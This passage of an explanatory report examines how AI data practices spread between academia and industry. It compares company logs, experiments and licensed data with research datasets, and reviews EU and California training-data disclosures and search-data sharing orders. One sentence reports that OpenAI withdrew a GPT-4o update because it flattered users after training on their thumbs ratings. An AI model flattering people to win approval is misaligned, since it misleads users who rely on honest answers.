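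Interviewees partly blamed their education. Their courses had used tidy, ready-made datasets, so they had little practice in collecting data or keeping it up to date. They said they had carried a habit from university into their work on deployed systems, which is close to what Denton and colleagues had in mind.

The interviews don't prove that academic training leads engineers to neglect data, because a company in a hurry could neglect its data even if none of its engineers had been to university. The interviewers chose fields where mistakes can have serious consequences and data is often scarce, so 92% is not an estimate for commercial AI in general. They also didn't compare people with different kinds of training, which would have helped separate the effect of education from that of deadlines and pay.

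### From datasheets to system cards

One practice that researchers brought with them made AI systems easier to hold to account. Timnit Gebru had worked on electronics at Apple before studying computer vision at Stanford. Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists the conditions they can withstand. In 2018 Gebru, then at Microsoft's research laboratory in New York, and six colleagues proposed that every dataset should have one too. It would record why people made the dataset, whom it describes, whether those people consented, how the makers cleaned the data and what it should not be used for.

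Gebru joined Google that year. She and other researchers there, led by Margaret Mitchell, proposed model cards, which are short documents that give a trained model's intended uses and its test results, broken down by group. A model's overall error rate is an average of the groups' error rates, weighted by each group's share of the test data, so it can hide a high error rate in a small group. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru had tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. If darker-skinned women made up 5% of a test set and everyone else had an error rate of 0.8%, the overall rate would be only 2.5%.

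Google published model cards for two of its commercial vision services in 2019. The development of the idea matches Gebru's career well. She knew datasheets from electronics, adapted them at one company, then helped extend them at Google.

OpenAI seems to have adopted model cards from published research rather than through hiring. It released a model card for its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and later released longer system cards, which cover a whole product, including its filters and release conditions. The system cards for DALL·E 2 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023) cite published work on model cards and system cards as their inspiration. Hugging Face, too, was already using model cards when Mitchell joined in 2021.

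Companies adopted the practice of testing models more readily than that of documenting data. In 2021 Gebru and her colleagues reported that Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun to try out datasheets internally, where outsiders can't read them. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for not describing GPT-4's training data, the information a datasheet is meant to provide. Whether a company adopts a practice evidently depends on what the company would lose by it as well as on who brings it.

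### Papers, courses and code

Much of this could have happened without anyone changing jobs. Krizhevsky put the code for running his kind of network on the web before he joined Google. In 2015, two years before he went to Tesla, Karpathy taught a Stanford course on neural networks for images, with notes and later videos that anyone could use. The Munich group also released its code and weights. An engineer who had never worked with any of them could learn a good deal from this material, more than Collins's physicists could from a journal, because someone else's program will usually run.

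A study by Azoulay and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The scientists they studied had fewer patents than papers, and the papers were cited in patents more often than the scientists' own patents were. Azoulay and colleagues note that this fits an earlier finding that most knowledge reaches industry from universities through open channels.

*Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) makes a broader comparison, covering the methods, tools, datasets and measures mentioned in papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022. Academic and company papers grew more alike, particularly after a change of technology. Researchers in both sectors reading the same papers could explain this, but so could hiring, and the study doesn't separate the two. Houssard's finding that mixed teams work more like company teams suggests that personal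 contact is a better explanation than reading, although researchers can join such teams without changing employer.

Companies act as if researchers carry something valuable with them. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, which anyone can read. According to TMTPost, Google still spent about $2.7 billion to get him back in 2024, and he left for OpenAI in June 2026. The price is a poor measure of what he knew, because the deal also gave Google a licence to his start-up's technology, and a company may hire someone partly to keep a rival from doing so.

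Hiring is likely to matter most for knowledge that companies don't publish. Google could rebuild AlexNet in 2012 because the Toronto group had described its network, its training data and its methods for augmenting that data. Nobody outside OpenAI could have rebuilt GPT-4's dataset in 2023 from what the company had published. An engineer who worked on such a dataset knows which sources helped, which filters did damage and which experiments failed, none of which a competitor can look up. Unpublished data practices are therefore most likely to spread through people who move between companies, or from a company back to a university, rather than through the academics Denton and colleagues wrote about.

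## What company data contains that research data lacks

Outsiders can't look up a company's filters or its failed experiments, but they can find out roughly what kinds of data it holds. European and Californian laws now require AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Researchers have also released a few collections that resemble what companies gather, so outsiders can compare individual records.

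### A research record beside a product log

Interaction data accumulates as people use a product, but research datasets can contain conversations too. In 2023 the Berkeley group behind Chatbot Arena released LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million conversations between visitors to its websites and 25 language models. The table compares an invented record in that format with an invented log entry for the same conversation at a chatbot company.

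| Field | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Product log |
|---|---|---|
| Model | vicuna-13b | Current model, test version B |
| Text | A request for a formula that adds up paid invoices, and the answer =SUMIF(B:B,"paid",C:C) | The same |
| Language | English | English |
| Content warnings | None | None |
| Person | – | Account 58213, 212 earlier conversations |
| Time, device and place | – | Tuesday 09:14, laptop, Leipzig |
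| Uploaded file | – | invoices.xlsx |
| What happened next | – | Copied the formula, returned four minutes later with an error message, pressed thumbs down |

The research record contains a correct formula. The log shows that the formula failed, and the location suggests why. The German version of the spreadsheet program uses a different name for the function and expects semicolons instead of commas.

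Companies don't publish the format of their logs, so part of the last column is guesswork. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, says OpenAI collects conversations, uploaded files, device identifiers, IP addresses and usage activity, among other things, and describes Anthropic's policy similarly. Neither description makes clear whether "usage" includes copying an answer. Only the company can see data from all its users, though users can request their own.

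WildChat, which Wenting Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, is somewhat closer to a product log. Its records include the time, country, browser details and a scrambled IP address, so researchers can group conversations from the same address. The Berkeley group also published 33,000 Arena conversations with visitors' votes. But none of these collections records whether anyone used the answers.

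### Experiments and sensor recordings

In a controlled experiment, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of its product. Each record holds the user, the version and what the user did afterwards. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the groups' averages is an estimate of the version's effect.

The effects that companies measure in experiments on their users are often tiny. In 2012 Facebook varied how many emotional posts appeared in the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week and counted the emotional words in what those people posted. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, an experimenter needs about 16/d² people in each group, or 40,000 in this case. Few university laboratories can recruit that many people, but a large website has that many visitors every day.

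Companies seldom release such records. One exception is the Upworthy Research Archive, which covers 32,487 tests of headlines on a news site. It gives the number of people who saw and clicked on each version but has no data on individuals. Chatbot companies run similar tests. In May 2025 OpenAI explained that it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o for flattering people, shortly after the update did well in a small test with users. The update had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

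Companies collect sensor recordings from vehicles and other devices. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, released 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each for research, which is less than six and a half hours of driving. Each scene contains images from five cameras, laser measurements of distance, and boxes that annotators drew around cars and pedestrians. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. A carmaker can also collect more examples of a rare situation from its fleet, as Tesla did with bicycles on racks. Researchers are limited to the scenes in the released dataset.

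### Commissioned, licensed and generated data

Companies also pay experts to create data. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, gives an idea of what such records look like. Each record contains a health conversation and a list of criteria that doctors wrote for judging the reply, such as whether it tells the user to call an ambulance. Each criterion is worth points, which can be negative for harmful advice. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria that the reply meets, divided by the highest possible total. 262 doctors wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations.

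Other commissioned records contain a worked solution or a simulated task. A simulated task includes a goal, a program that checks whether the model reached it, and a setting such as a copy of an online shop. The buyer usually keeps this material. It can be expensive, and the market for it is large. LawSnap (2026), a legal news service, describes one supplier, Mercor, as a $10 billion company.

Licensed archives hold details that a web page may lack, such as earlier versions, keywords and corrections. Other companies can often license the same archive if they can afford it. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google was paying Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. But *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that exclusive deals are beginning to appear.

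A record of model-generated data might hold a task, a model's answer, the model's name and the result of an automatic check. Anyone can buy answers from a public model, subject to terms that forbid using them to build a competitor, but only people inside a company can get answers from a model it hasn't released. Companies may count generated data as their own. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), for example, divides the company's proprietary datasets into those it commissioned and those made from "synthetic distilled data".

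### Two summaries under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's template has a section on the model, one on data sources and one on processing. The answers about data sources in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 come to this:

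| Source | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Yes, including Common Crawl | Yes, including Common Crawl |
| Commercially licensed data | "Other": partnerships that may include archives and metadata | Yes |
| Other private datasets | Yes, none named | Yes, none named |
| The company's own crawling | Yes, about March 2013 to May 2026 | Yes, March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Users of this model | No | Yes |
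| Users of other products | Yes, such as ChatGPT and Codex | Yes |
| Synthetic data | Yes, partly from GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 | Yes, partly from unreleased models |
| Anything else | Work by experienced professionals | Physical texts the company acquired |

The two summaries are good evidence that both companies train on most types of proprietary data, alongside the public archive that many university researchers use, but they contain almost nothing about quantities. Both companies ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text, the highest range on the form, which covers both 11 trillion and 100 trillion. The template has no question about how much each source contributed, so the answers would be the same whether user conversations made up a tenth of the text or a hundred-thousandth. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the Commission for accepting such broad ranges.

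Some answers are also hard to interpret. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so its crawler can't have started in March 2013. The date may refer to pages that somebody else collected. OpenAI wrote in its California disclosure that it began collecting data in about 2018.

Anthropic and OpenAI may also have given different answers about data from users of the model itself because they read the question differently. A new model has no public users before its release, but Anthropic notes that it may train on its employees' use of internal versions. OpenAI answered "no" and doesn't mention employee use, so it is unclear from its answer whether its staff's use of unreleased models contributes data.

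The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades these summaries. By early December 2026, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab had found 80 summaries and judged that another 46 models should have one. It gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5 a C, and gave both a D+ for usefulness. The best grades went to small developers such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss team behind the open model Apertus.

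AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that in August no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template calls for the most relevant domains. Most developers using Common Crawl didn't specify which version, so website owners couldn't check whether it contained their pages.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) grades how well developers filled in the template for these summaries, which isn't quite the same as how much they revealed. An evaluator answers up to 242 questions, scoring each answer 0, ½ or 1 and giving more weight to important ones, and a colleague checks the result. Bria AI, which makes image generators, got an A for usefulness, but it had trained only on licensed data, and the template asks for relatively little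 about such data. A company with a large private archive could therefore score well without describing much of what is in it.

The EU's AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August. Later summaries may be more detailed as a result.

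### Disclosures in California and the transparency index

California's law AB 2013 has required a similar document since January 2026. The document covers twelve kinds of information, including the sources of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, and whether it contains personal information. Shen and colleagues recount how lawmakers weakened the bill after objections about trade secrets, for example by replacing "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary".

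OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and names no dataset. It covers partners' data, users' data and human trainers' work in a single sentence. Google's summary is also brief and applies to products from YouTube to Gemini. Shen and colleagues found that Anthropic's was the most detailed of the three, but still not specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

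Even these general statements are hard to check. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a model's answers whether the people in its training data consented, or what the company paid its annotators. A model may have learned from a document that it never reproduces. Evidence that a statement is false would probably have to come from a worker, a supplier or a user who knew the facts.

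xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". A federal court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute asked the appeal court to uphold the refusal in July 2026. xAI has an obvious interest in exaggerating the value of secrecy, but its argument does suggest that at least one developer doesn't regard its data as interchangeable with what anyone can download.

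The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, also measures voluntary disclosure. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build models and what happens after release. AICatNews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports an average score of 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored highest, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

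Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used stricter versions of several questions and scored four companies for the first time, so the fall doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. The index also predates nearly all the EU summaries, so it is better evidence of what developers chose to disclose than of what they disclose now that the law requires it.

### Terms for training on conversations

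The main chatbot companies now generally train on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user objects. Until 25 September 2025, Anthropic trained on chats only if users turned the setting on, according to Wheeler (2025), *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Under the new terms, Anthropic may train on chats unless users turn the setting off. OpenAI offers a similar switch. LawSnap cites a Stanford study of six leading developers, all of which trained on conversations by default.

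Anthropic's EU summary is less clear about this. It mentions chats from people who send feedback or otherwise choose to allow the use of their data, but it doesn't mention that the setting allowing this use is on by default.

According to ConductAtlas's account of Anthropic's January 2026 policy, even after a user opts out of training, the company may still train on conversations that someone flags for a safety review or that the user submits as feedback. A user who opts out and later presses thumbs down may therefore be giving Anthropic that conversation for training.

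In their business contracts, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promise not to train on customers' content by default. They therefore process a great deal of data they have agreed not to train on, including much of the professional work people do with their models. This may be one reason they pay professionals to create examples of such work.

### Public samples and the companies' own traffic

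WildChat contains about a million conversations, with 2.5 million exchanges, from April 2023 to May 2024. OpenAI staff and academic colleagues reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. At that rate, ChatGPT took about 85 seconds to receive as many messages as WildChat has exchanges.

The public samples also come from unusual groups of people. WildChat collected conversations by offering free access to OpenAI's models through a page on Hugging Face, with no account required. LMSYS-Chat-1M drew on the Vicuna demonstration and Chatbot Arena, and acknowledges that most visitors were researchers and hobbyists who wanted to try new models. Each dataset covers a little over 200,000 IP addresses, while ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025.

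This affects what people ask about. WildChat classified 61.9% of first requests in English conversations as help with writing, including creative writing. In the ChatGPT study, writing of every kind made up about 28% of messages, and fiction only 1.4%. The categories don't match exactly and the ChatGPT sample is a year newer, but a difference this large is unlikely to come from definitions alone. By WildChat's measure, more than 10% of its users' messages were toxic, perhaps because an anonymous free service attracts people who want to test its limits.

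Different companies see different traffic too. Programming made up 4.2% of messages in the ChatGPT study, which covered consumer accounts. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that computing and mathematical tasks accounted for 37.2% of the Claude conversations it analysed. Anthropic's category is broader, but Claude was also especially popular with programmers. Even one company's complete logs would therefore give a researcher a poor picture of how people use chatbots in general.

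Both companies published percentages but kept the conversations private. To protect privacy, nobody on the ChatGPT study read users' messages, and a language model sorted them into categories instead. To check whether the model sorted messages as people would, the team compared its decisions with human judgements on messages from WildChat, a public research dataset. OpenAI had billions of its own conversations, but it used WildChat because that dataset's users had agreed to let others read theirs.

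### Consent and ethics review

People had to agree to the collection and publication of their chats before using WildChat's service. The Allen Institute for AI's legal team reviewed the release, and the dataset's creators removed the personal details their software could detect. Users of LMSYS's websites accepted terms that let the group release their conversations.

Many research datasets involve no such agreement. In the United States, federally funded researchers who study people normally need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks and checks how participants will consent. Many universities apply the same rules to other research. But the rules exempt much research that uses existing, publicly available information, and a board may decide that collecting public web pages doesn't count as research on people. A team could therefore need approval to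 interview twenty people about their holiday photographs, but not to download millions of such photographs from the web.

The exemption assumes that reusing public information does little further harm. This is doubtful for a face dataset, because a photograph from a family's public web page can be used to train software that recognises strangers. The assumption is easier to defend for a dataset of government reports.

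Companies that do no federally funded research usually don't need an ethics board's approval to study their users. They rely on terms of service and must follow privacy law, which in the EU also applies to universities. When Facebook published its experiment on emotions in 2014, two of the three authors had links to Cornell University. Cornell's ethics board had decided it didn't need to review the work because Facebook had run the experiment and the academics had seen only the results. The journal later published an expression of concern that Facebook might not have obtained informed consent or let people opt out.

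The experts who write tasks and grading criteria know that they are producing training data, and they sign a contract and are paid for it. In that respect, they have agreed more clearly to the use of their work than the people whose photographs are in ImageNet.

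## Whether company data differs in scale or in kind

Companies have records of conversations with users' reactions attached, experimental results, and recordings from cars, and most researchers have none of these. But a researcher with enough public data might be able to train an equally good model, in which case the difference would be one of scale. People already disagreed about this more than a decade before Denton and colleagues complained about it.

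### The argument for scale

The best-known argument for the importance of scale is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, published in 2009 by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, three researchers at Google. They compared two collections of English. The Brown Corpus has a million words, with hand-corrected tags for parts of speech. Google's 2006 collection counts word sequences in a trillion words of web text, including spelling mistakes and broken sentences. They thought the web collection's size, a million times that of the Brown Corpus, mattered more than its faults.

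Halevy and colleagues drew their main evidence from speech recognition and machine translation, where simple models with a lot of data had regularly beaten elaborate models with less. They also cited a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted car from a photograph and fills the hole with pieces of other photographs. The program worked badly with thousands of photographs to draw on but quite well with millions. Halevy and colleagues suggested that many tasks have a similar threshold, and that a billion or so examples may cover nearly every distinction people care about.

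They also discuss company data, but as one more large source. They list user interactions last among web collections, after links, videos, images and tables. They describe combining search logs with web pages, because a query such as "Apple Computer stock price" can help a program confirm that companies have stock prices. This is close to the attitude that Denton and colleagues describe, and it comes from people who worked with company data.

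Another of their arguments suggests that company data differs in kind. They attribute the success of machine translation to people translating documents every day, which means the web already contains examples of the behaviour a program should imitate. Part-of-speech tagging had no such supply, because nobody labels parts of speech in the ordinary course of work. By this reasoning, it matters a great deal which behaviour people have recorded, and only a search company has a full record of what its users typed and then clicked.

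### The argument for kind

boyd and Crawford (2012), in *Critical Questions for Big Data*, wrote that the change brought by large collections of data about people was not "just a matter of scale". Both worked at Microsoft Research. They argued that the size of a dataset means nothing until one knows how somebody chose the sample.

Their main example is Twitter. A few companies could buy the "firehose", which in theory carried every public tweet. Most researchers got about 10% or 1% of the tweets, without knowing whether Twitter picked them at random. If Twitter had already removed spam and pornography, even a billion tweets would give an inaccurate count of how often people mention those subjects. By Twitter's own figures, 40% of active users signed in only to read, so collections of tweets left them out.

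Records can also measure the wrong thing. Phone data may show that people spend more time with colleagues than with their spouses, but that doesn't mean the colleagues matter more to them.

Most of these objections apply to companies as much as to universities. boyd and Crawford argued that company data supports some conclusions and not others, whatever its size, but they did not claim that it is better. They complained about access to it, because outsiders can't check research done on private data, and researchers who need a company's permission may avoid questions it would dislike.

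Denton and colleagues discuss a similar criticism by Zeynep Tufekci, who called Twitter the fruit fly of social media research because researchers had come to treat its peculiar features and users as representative of social life in general. But Denton and colleagues don't explain what would make company data different in kind, so their claim is hard to test. Halevy and colleagues were concerned with how accurately a program does a task, while boyd and Crawford were concerned with what a person may conclude from the records, so the two concerns need separate tests.

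### Comparing error curves

As the number of training examples n grows, a model's error often falls roughly along the curve

L(n) = E + A/nᵃ

E, the floor, is the error that would remain with unlimited data from the same source. A determines the size of the error that more data can remove, and a, the slope, determines how quickly that error shrinks as data is added.

Suppose a company wants to sort its customers' photographs, and that training on a research dataset gives E = 0.10, A = 2 and a = 0.25. With 10,000 photographs, nᵃ is 10 and the error is 0.10 + 2/10, or 30%. With 100 million it is 12%. If the company's own photographs differ only in scale, they lie on the same curve, and an engineer who trains on a random 10,000 of them will also get 30%. These invented curves show two ways in which they might not:

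| Training data | Curve | Error at 10,000 | Error at 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research dataset | 0.10 + 2/n^0.25 | 30% | 12% |
| Company data with a lower floor | 0.04 + 2/n^0.25 | 24% | 6% |
| Company data with a steeper slope | 0.10 + 20/n^0.5 | 30% | 10.2% |

The lowest achievable error might be lower with the company data because each photograph comes with its album's title, which helps when the picture alone is ambiguous. The research dataset would need about 42,000 photographs to reach an error of 24%, and adding more could never reduce it to 6%.

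The slope might be steeper because the company collects cases its network gets wrong, as Tesla did, instead of near-copies of what it already has. Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that selecting examples carefully can have this effect. The two collections look identical at 10,000 photographs, but the research dataset would need a trillion to reach the 10.2% that the company reaches with 100 million, so the test needs to compare several sizes.

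If only A differs, the gap is still one of scale, because a researcher could close it by collecting more photographs. When a is 0.25, halving A has the same effect as multiplying n by 2⁴, or 16, so the researcher would need 16 photographs to match each of the company's.

Whether company data differs in scale or in kind also depends on the test photographs. However much data is added, a model trained on a public collection may still make many errors on customers' blurred snapshots and few on web pictures, while the reverse may be true of a model trained on the company's collection. Company data can therefore differ in kind for one product and only in scale for another.

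### Questions that more records can't answer

Some questions are about what would happen if a product behaved differently. Suppose a streaming service recommends one film to each visitor, choosing at random with fixed probabilities, and keeps this log:

| Film | Probability of recommending it | Recommendations | Visitors who watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 800 | 80 |
| B | 0.2 | 200 | 40 |
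| C | 0 | 0 | – |

At present 12% of visitors watch the recommended film. To estimate the rate under a new rule without trying it, an analyst can reweight the logged outcomes:

V = (1/n) Σ rᵢ · π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/pᵢ

For visit i, xᵢ is what the service knew about the visitor, aᵢ is the film it recommended, pᵢ is the probability that it would choose that film, and rᵢ is 1 if the visitor watched and 0 otherwise. The new rule would have made the same choice with probability π(aᵢ|xᵢ). Outcomes that the new rule would produce more often are given more weight.

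If the new rule recommends A and B half the time each, every viewing of A counts as 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and every viewing of B counts as 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The estimate is (80 × 0.625 + 40 × 2.5)/1,000, or 15%.

If the new rule recommends B and C half the time each, B contributes 10 percentage points, as before. C could contribute from 0 points, if no one would watch it, to 50, if everyone would, so the true rate is between 10% and 60%. Even a log of a billion visits under the old rule would not narrow that range, because the service never recommended C.

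If the service recommended C in 1% of a million visits, it would have 10,000 outcomes, enough to estimate C's rate to within about 0.7 points. A company can run that experiment, but a researcher with a copy of the old log can't. But owning the log doesn't help a company that never experiments, and many products always show the highest-ranked item, which gives every other item a probability of zero. The method also requires correct values of pᵢ. If an employee sometimes overrode the program and the log doesn't record it, the weights will be wrong.

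Outsiders can occasionally run the experiment themselves. *An engine not a camera* (2024) measured how often people clicked on Google's search results after the researchers reordered them. Clicks depended on position as well as content. Researchers can't separate these two effects using a log in which the same page always comes first.

### Google's private photographs

In 2017 Chen Sun and three colleagues at Google and Carnegie Mellon University returned to the 2009 argument in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*. They used JFT-300M, a larger version of the private photo collection that Hinton had worked with at Google. An algorithm had labelled its 300 million photographs with about 18,000 categories, using web text, links between pages and user feedback. The researchers estimated that about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

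They trained networks on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million photographs and on the whole collection, then fine-tuned each network on public benchmarks. Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of photographs, with no sign of levelling off. On COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures, the network trained on the full collection reached an average precision of 37.4, compared with 34.3 for one that started from ImageNet. On ImageNet itself, using more than 200 times as much data raised accuracy modestly, from 77.5% to 79.2%.

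This is evidence for scale, and for the claim that size can outweigh messy labels. But the samples all came from JFT-300M, so the experiment only shows the effect of adding more company data. The test described above needs a JFT sample and a public dataset of equal size. That comparison would have been especially interesting because JFT's labels drew on user feedback that nobody else had. Outsiders couldn't make it either, because Google never released the dataset.

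### LAION and OpenAI's image data

A closer comparison was possible with CLIP because OpenAI had released the models, though not the 400 million image-text pairs it trained them on. For *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), Mehdi Cherti and colleagues trained models of the same design on up to two billion pairs from LAION's public collection.

They fitted the error to βCᵅ, where C is the computing used in training, which grows with the size of the network and the number of examples it processes. A more negative α means that the error falls faster:

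| Task | α with LAION data | α with OpenAI's data | Fall in error from ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | −0.11 | −0.16 | 22% for LAION, 31% for OpenAI |
| Matching pictures and captions in COCO | −0.08 | −0.05 | 17% for LAION, 11% for OpenAI |

The slopes differ, which is evidence that company data differs in kind, but each collection was better for one of the tasks. The comparison assumes that OpenAI trained its models in much the same way, and it estimates the slopes from only a few released models. The formula also has no floor, and its horizontal axis is computing, so the comparison is only related to the test above.

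In *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023), Hu Xu and colleagues at Meta tried to find out what was special about OpenAI's data. OpenAI had published a short description of its method, which began with a list of 500,000 search terms. The Meta team rebuilt the list from Wikipedia and WordNet and looked for the terms in the captions of pictures from Common Crawl. About 1.6 billion pairs of pictures and captions matched.

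The team then set a limit of 20,000 pairs per term to stop common terms from dominating. If two million captions contained a term, each had a 1% chance of being selected through that term. If only 500 contained it, the team kept them all. This left 400 million pairs, the same number that OpenAI had used.

A medium-sized network trained on the reconstruction, called MetaCLIP, reached 70.8% on ImageNet, compared with 68.3% for OpenAI's model and about 67% for one trained on 400 million LAION pairs. Training on the whole unbalanced pool of 1.6 billion pairs gave worse results than training on a balanced subset a quarter of the size, which is hard to explain if dataset size is what matters.

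OpenAI's data behaved differently from LAION's, apparently because of how OpenAI chose it. In MetaCLIP, Meta worked out the selection method and did at least as well with public web pages. OpenAI's search terms may also explain why its advantage appeared on ImageNet but not on caption matching, since they included WordNet's nouns, from which ImageNet takes its categories.

### Search logs

Anyone can crawl the web, but only a search engine's owner can record what its users click. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent estimate of what those records are worth, based on internal logs from Microsoft's Bing.

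The economists took 43,991 search terms that nobody had entered on Bing for a year and tracked them through the next. As searches for a term accumulated, Bing had more clicks to learn from. They measured quality by the share of searches in which the user clicked the top result. That share can also change for other reasons, since people searching for a news story on the first day may be keener to read about it than people checking a date a month later. The economists therefore counted only changes that came from Bing putting a different page at the top.

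They fitted the click rate after n searches to

r(n) = α + β(n^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

and estimated θ at 0.95. When θ is close to 1 the curve is nearly logarithmic, so each doubling of n adds about the same amount. Going from one search to 5,000, a little over twelve doublings, raised the click rate by 6.1 percentage points, or half a point per doubling. Access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

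Sharing Google's data would hardly affect competition. In a simulation of the US desktop search market by economists, Google's share stays at 88.9% and the average user gains about one cent a year. Users don't seem to respond much to better results. In an experiment with 2,354 people, the economists paid some Google users to switch to Bing and reversed the order of Bing's results for part of that group. The reversal cut Bing's share by 3.4 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero.

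These results support the view that company data differs in scale, with returns that diminish quickly. But the simulation partly assumes this answer, because it gives Bing the click rate it would have with a larger market share of its own, and so treats a Google record as equal in value to a Bing record. If Google's users search differently, or if Google records things that Bing doesn't, the estimate won't reflect that. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative because it requires strong assumptions. They also note that it extrapolates from new search terms to popular ones, though they think the close fit of their curve makes this less of a concern. Three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google.

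Averages may also hide the searches for which data matters most. On Bing, 38.7% of searches are for terms that people enter fewer than 100 times a year. A gain of half a point per doubling of data matters more for these terms, which have yet to go through their first few doublings.

In a 2023 study of Yahoo search logs, Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi found that results for a search term improved faster when the people searching for it had longer histories on record. A search engine therefore improves more per record from a log that links each person's searches than from an anonymous log of the same length. This supports the view that company data differs in kind, provided that people with long histories are otherwise similar to people with short ones.

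### Orders to share Google's search data

Judges and regulators now have to decide which search records rivals should get. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. According to Fortune (2025), his remedy requires Google to share parts of its search index and user-interaction data with "qualified competitors", but none of its advertising data. The remedies last six years, and a technical committee will help enforce them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute objected that the judge had narrowed the government's proposals so much that they might not work. The institute said Google's index was at least ten times the size of its nearest rival's.

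Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that he refused on 7 May because the sharing was still months away, but left Google free to ask again. In October, Google urged the appeal court to overturn the monopoly verdict itself, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December. If the remedy survives, comparing rivals' results before and after they receive the data will be a much better test than any simulation.

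The European Commission has gone further, issuing binding rules in July that require Google to share anonymized search data with rivals. Both search engines and AI chatbots that search the web can qualify (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). The terms include daily records, locations down to small regions, and five years of access at cost-based prices (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Google went to court in late September to have the order suspended, citing privacy (The News International, 2026, *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*).

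Google had wanted to remove more than 90% of unique queries from the data, as the title of Rijo's article indicates. Most unique queries are rare, so rivals could still have received a very large number of records, nearly all about popular searches. They would have had no clicks for the missing queries, much as the streaming log has no viewings of film C. Such a filter helps protect privacy, because an unusual query can identify the person who typed it. But the records that reveal the most about people are often the ones a rival can't get elsewhere.

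Even a complete log of clicks shows only which of Google's results people preferred, not whether they would have preferred a page that Google never displayed.

### Recommendation data

Researchers who study recommendations have long relied on MovieLens, a film-rating site run by the University of Minnesota. In *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens: What Does it Mean?*, Yu-chen Fan and colleagues examined how users come to rate films there. New users rate films that the site suggests in order to learn their tastes. They mostly rate films they have already seen, whereas customers of a streaming service are choosing what to watch next. A program can therefore do well on MovieLens by predicting what the site will suggest, and a larger MovieLens would have the same problem.

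Companies' production logs are also far bigger than public research datasets. Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta wrote in 2024 that large recommendation systems handle tens of billions of user actions a day and use thousands of pieces of information about users and items. Yambda, which the Russian company Yandex released in 2025, is one of the largest public datasets of this type, with 4.79 billion actions by a million users of its music service. A production system handling ten billion actions a day would collect as many in under twelve hours.

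Yambda does have a field that older public datasets lack. It marks whether each listener found a track independently or through a recommendation. Two other releases deal directly with the problem of missing actions:

- The Open Bandit Dataset (2020) comes from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website. It has more than 26 million records, some from a period when the site chose which clothes to show at random, and it gives the probability of each choice. Anyone can use the reweighting formula on it.
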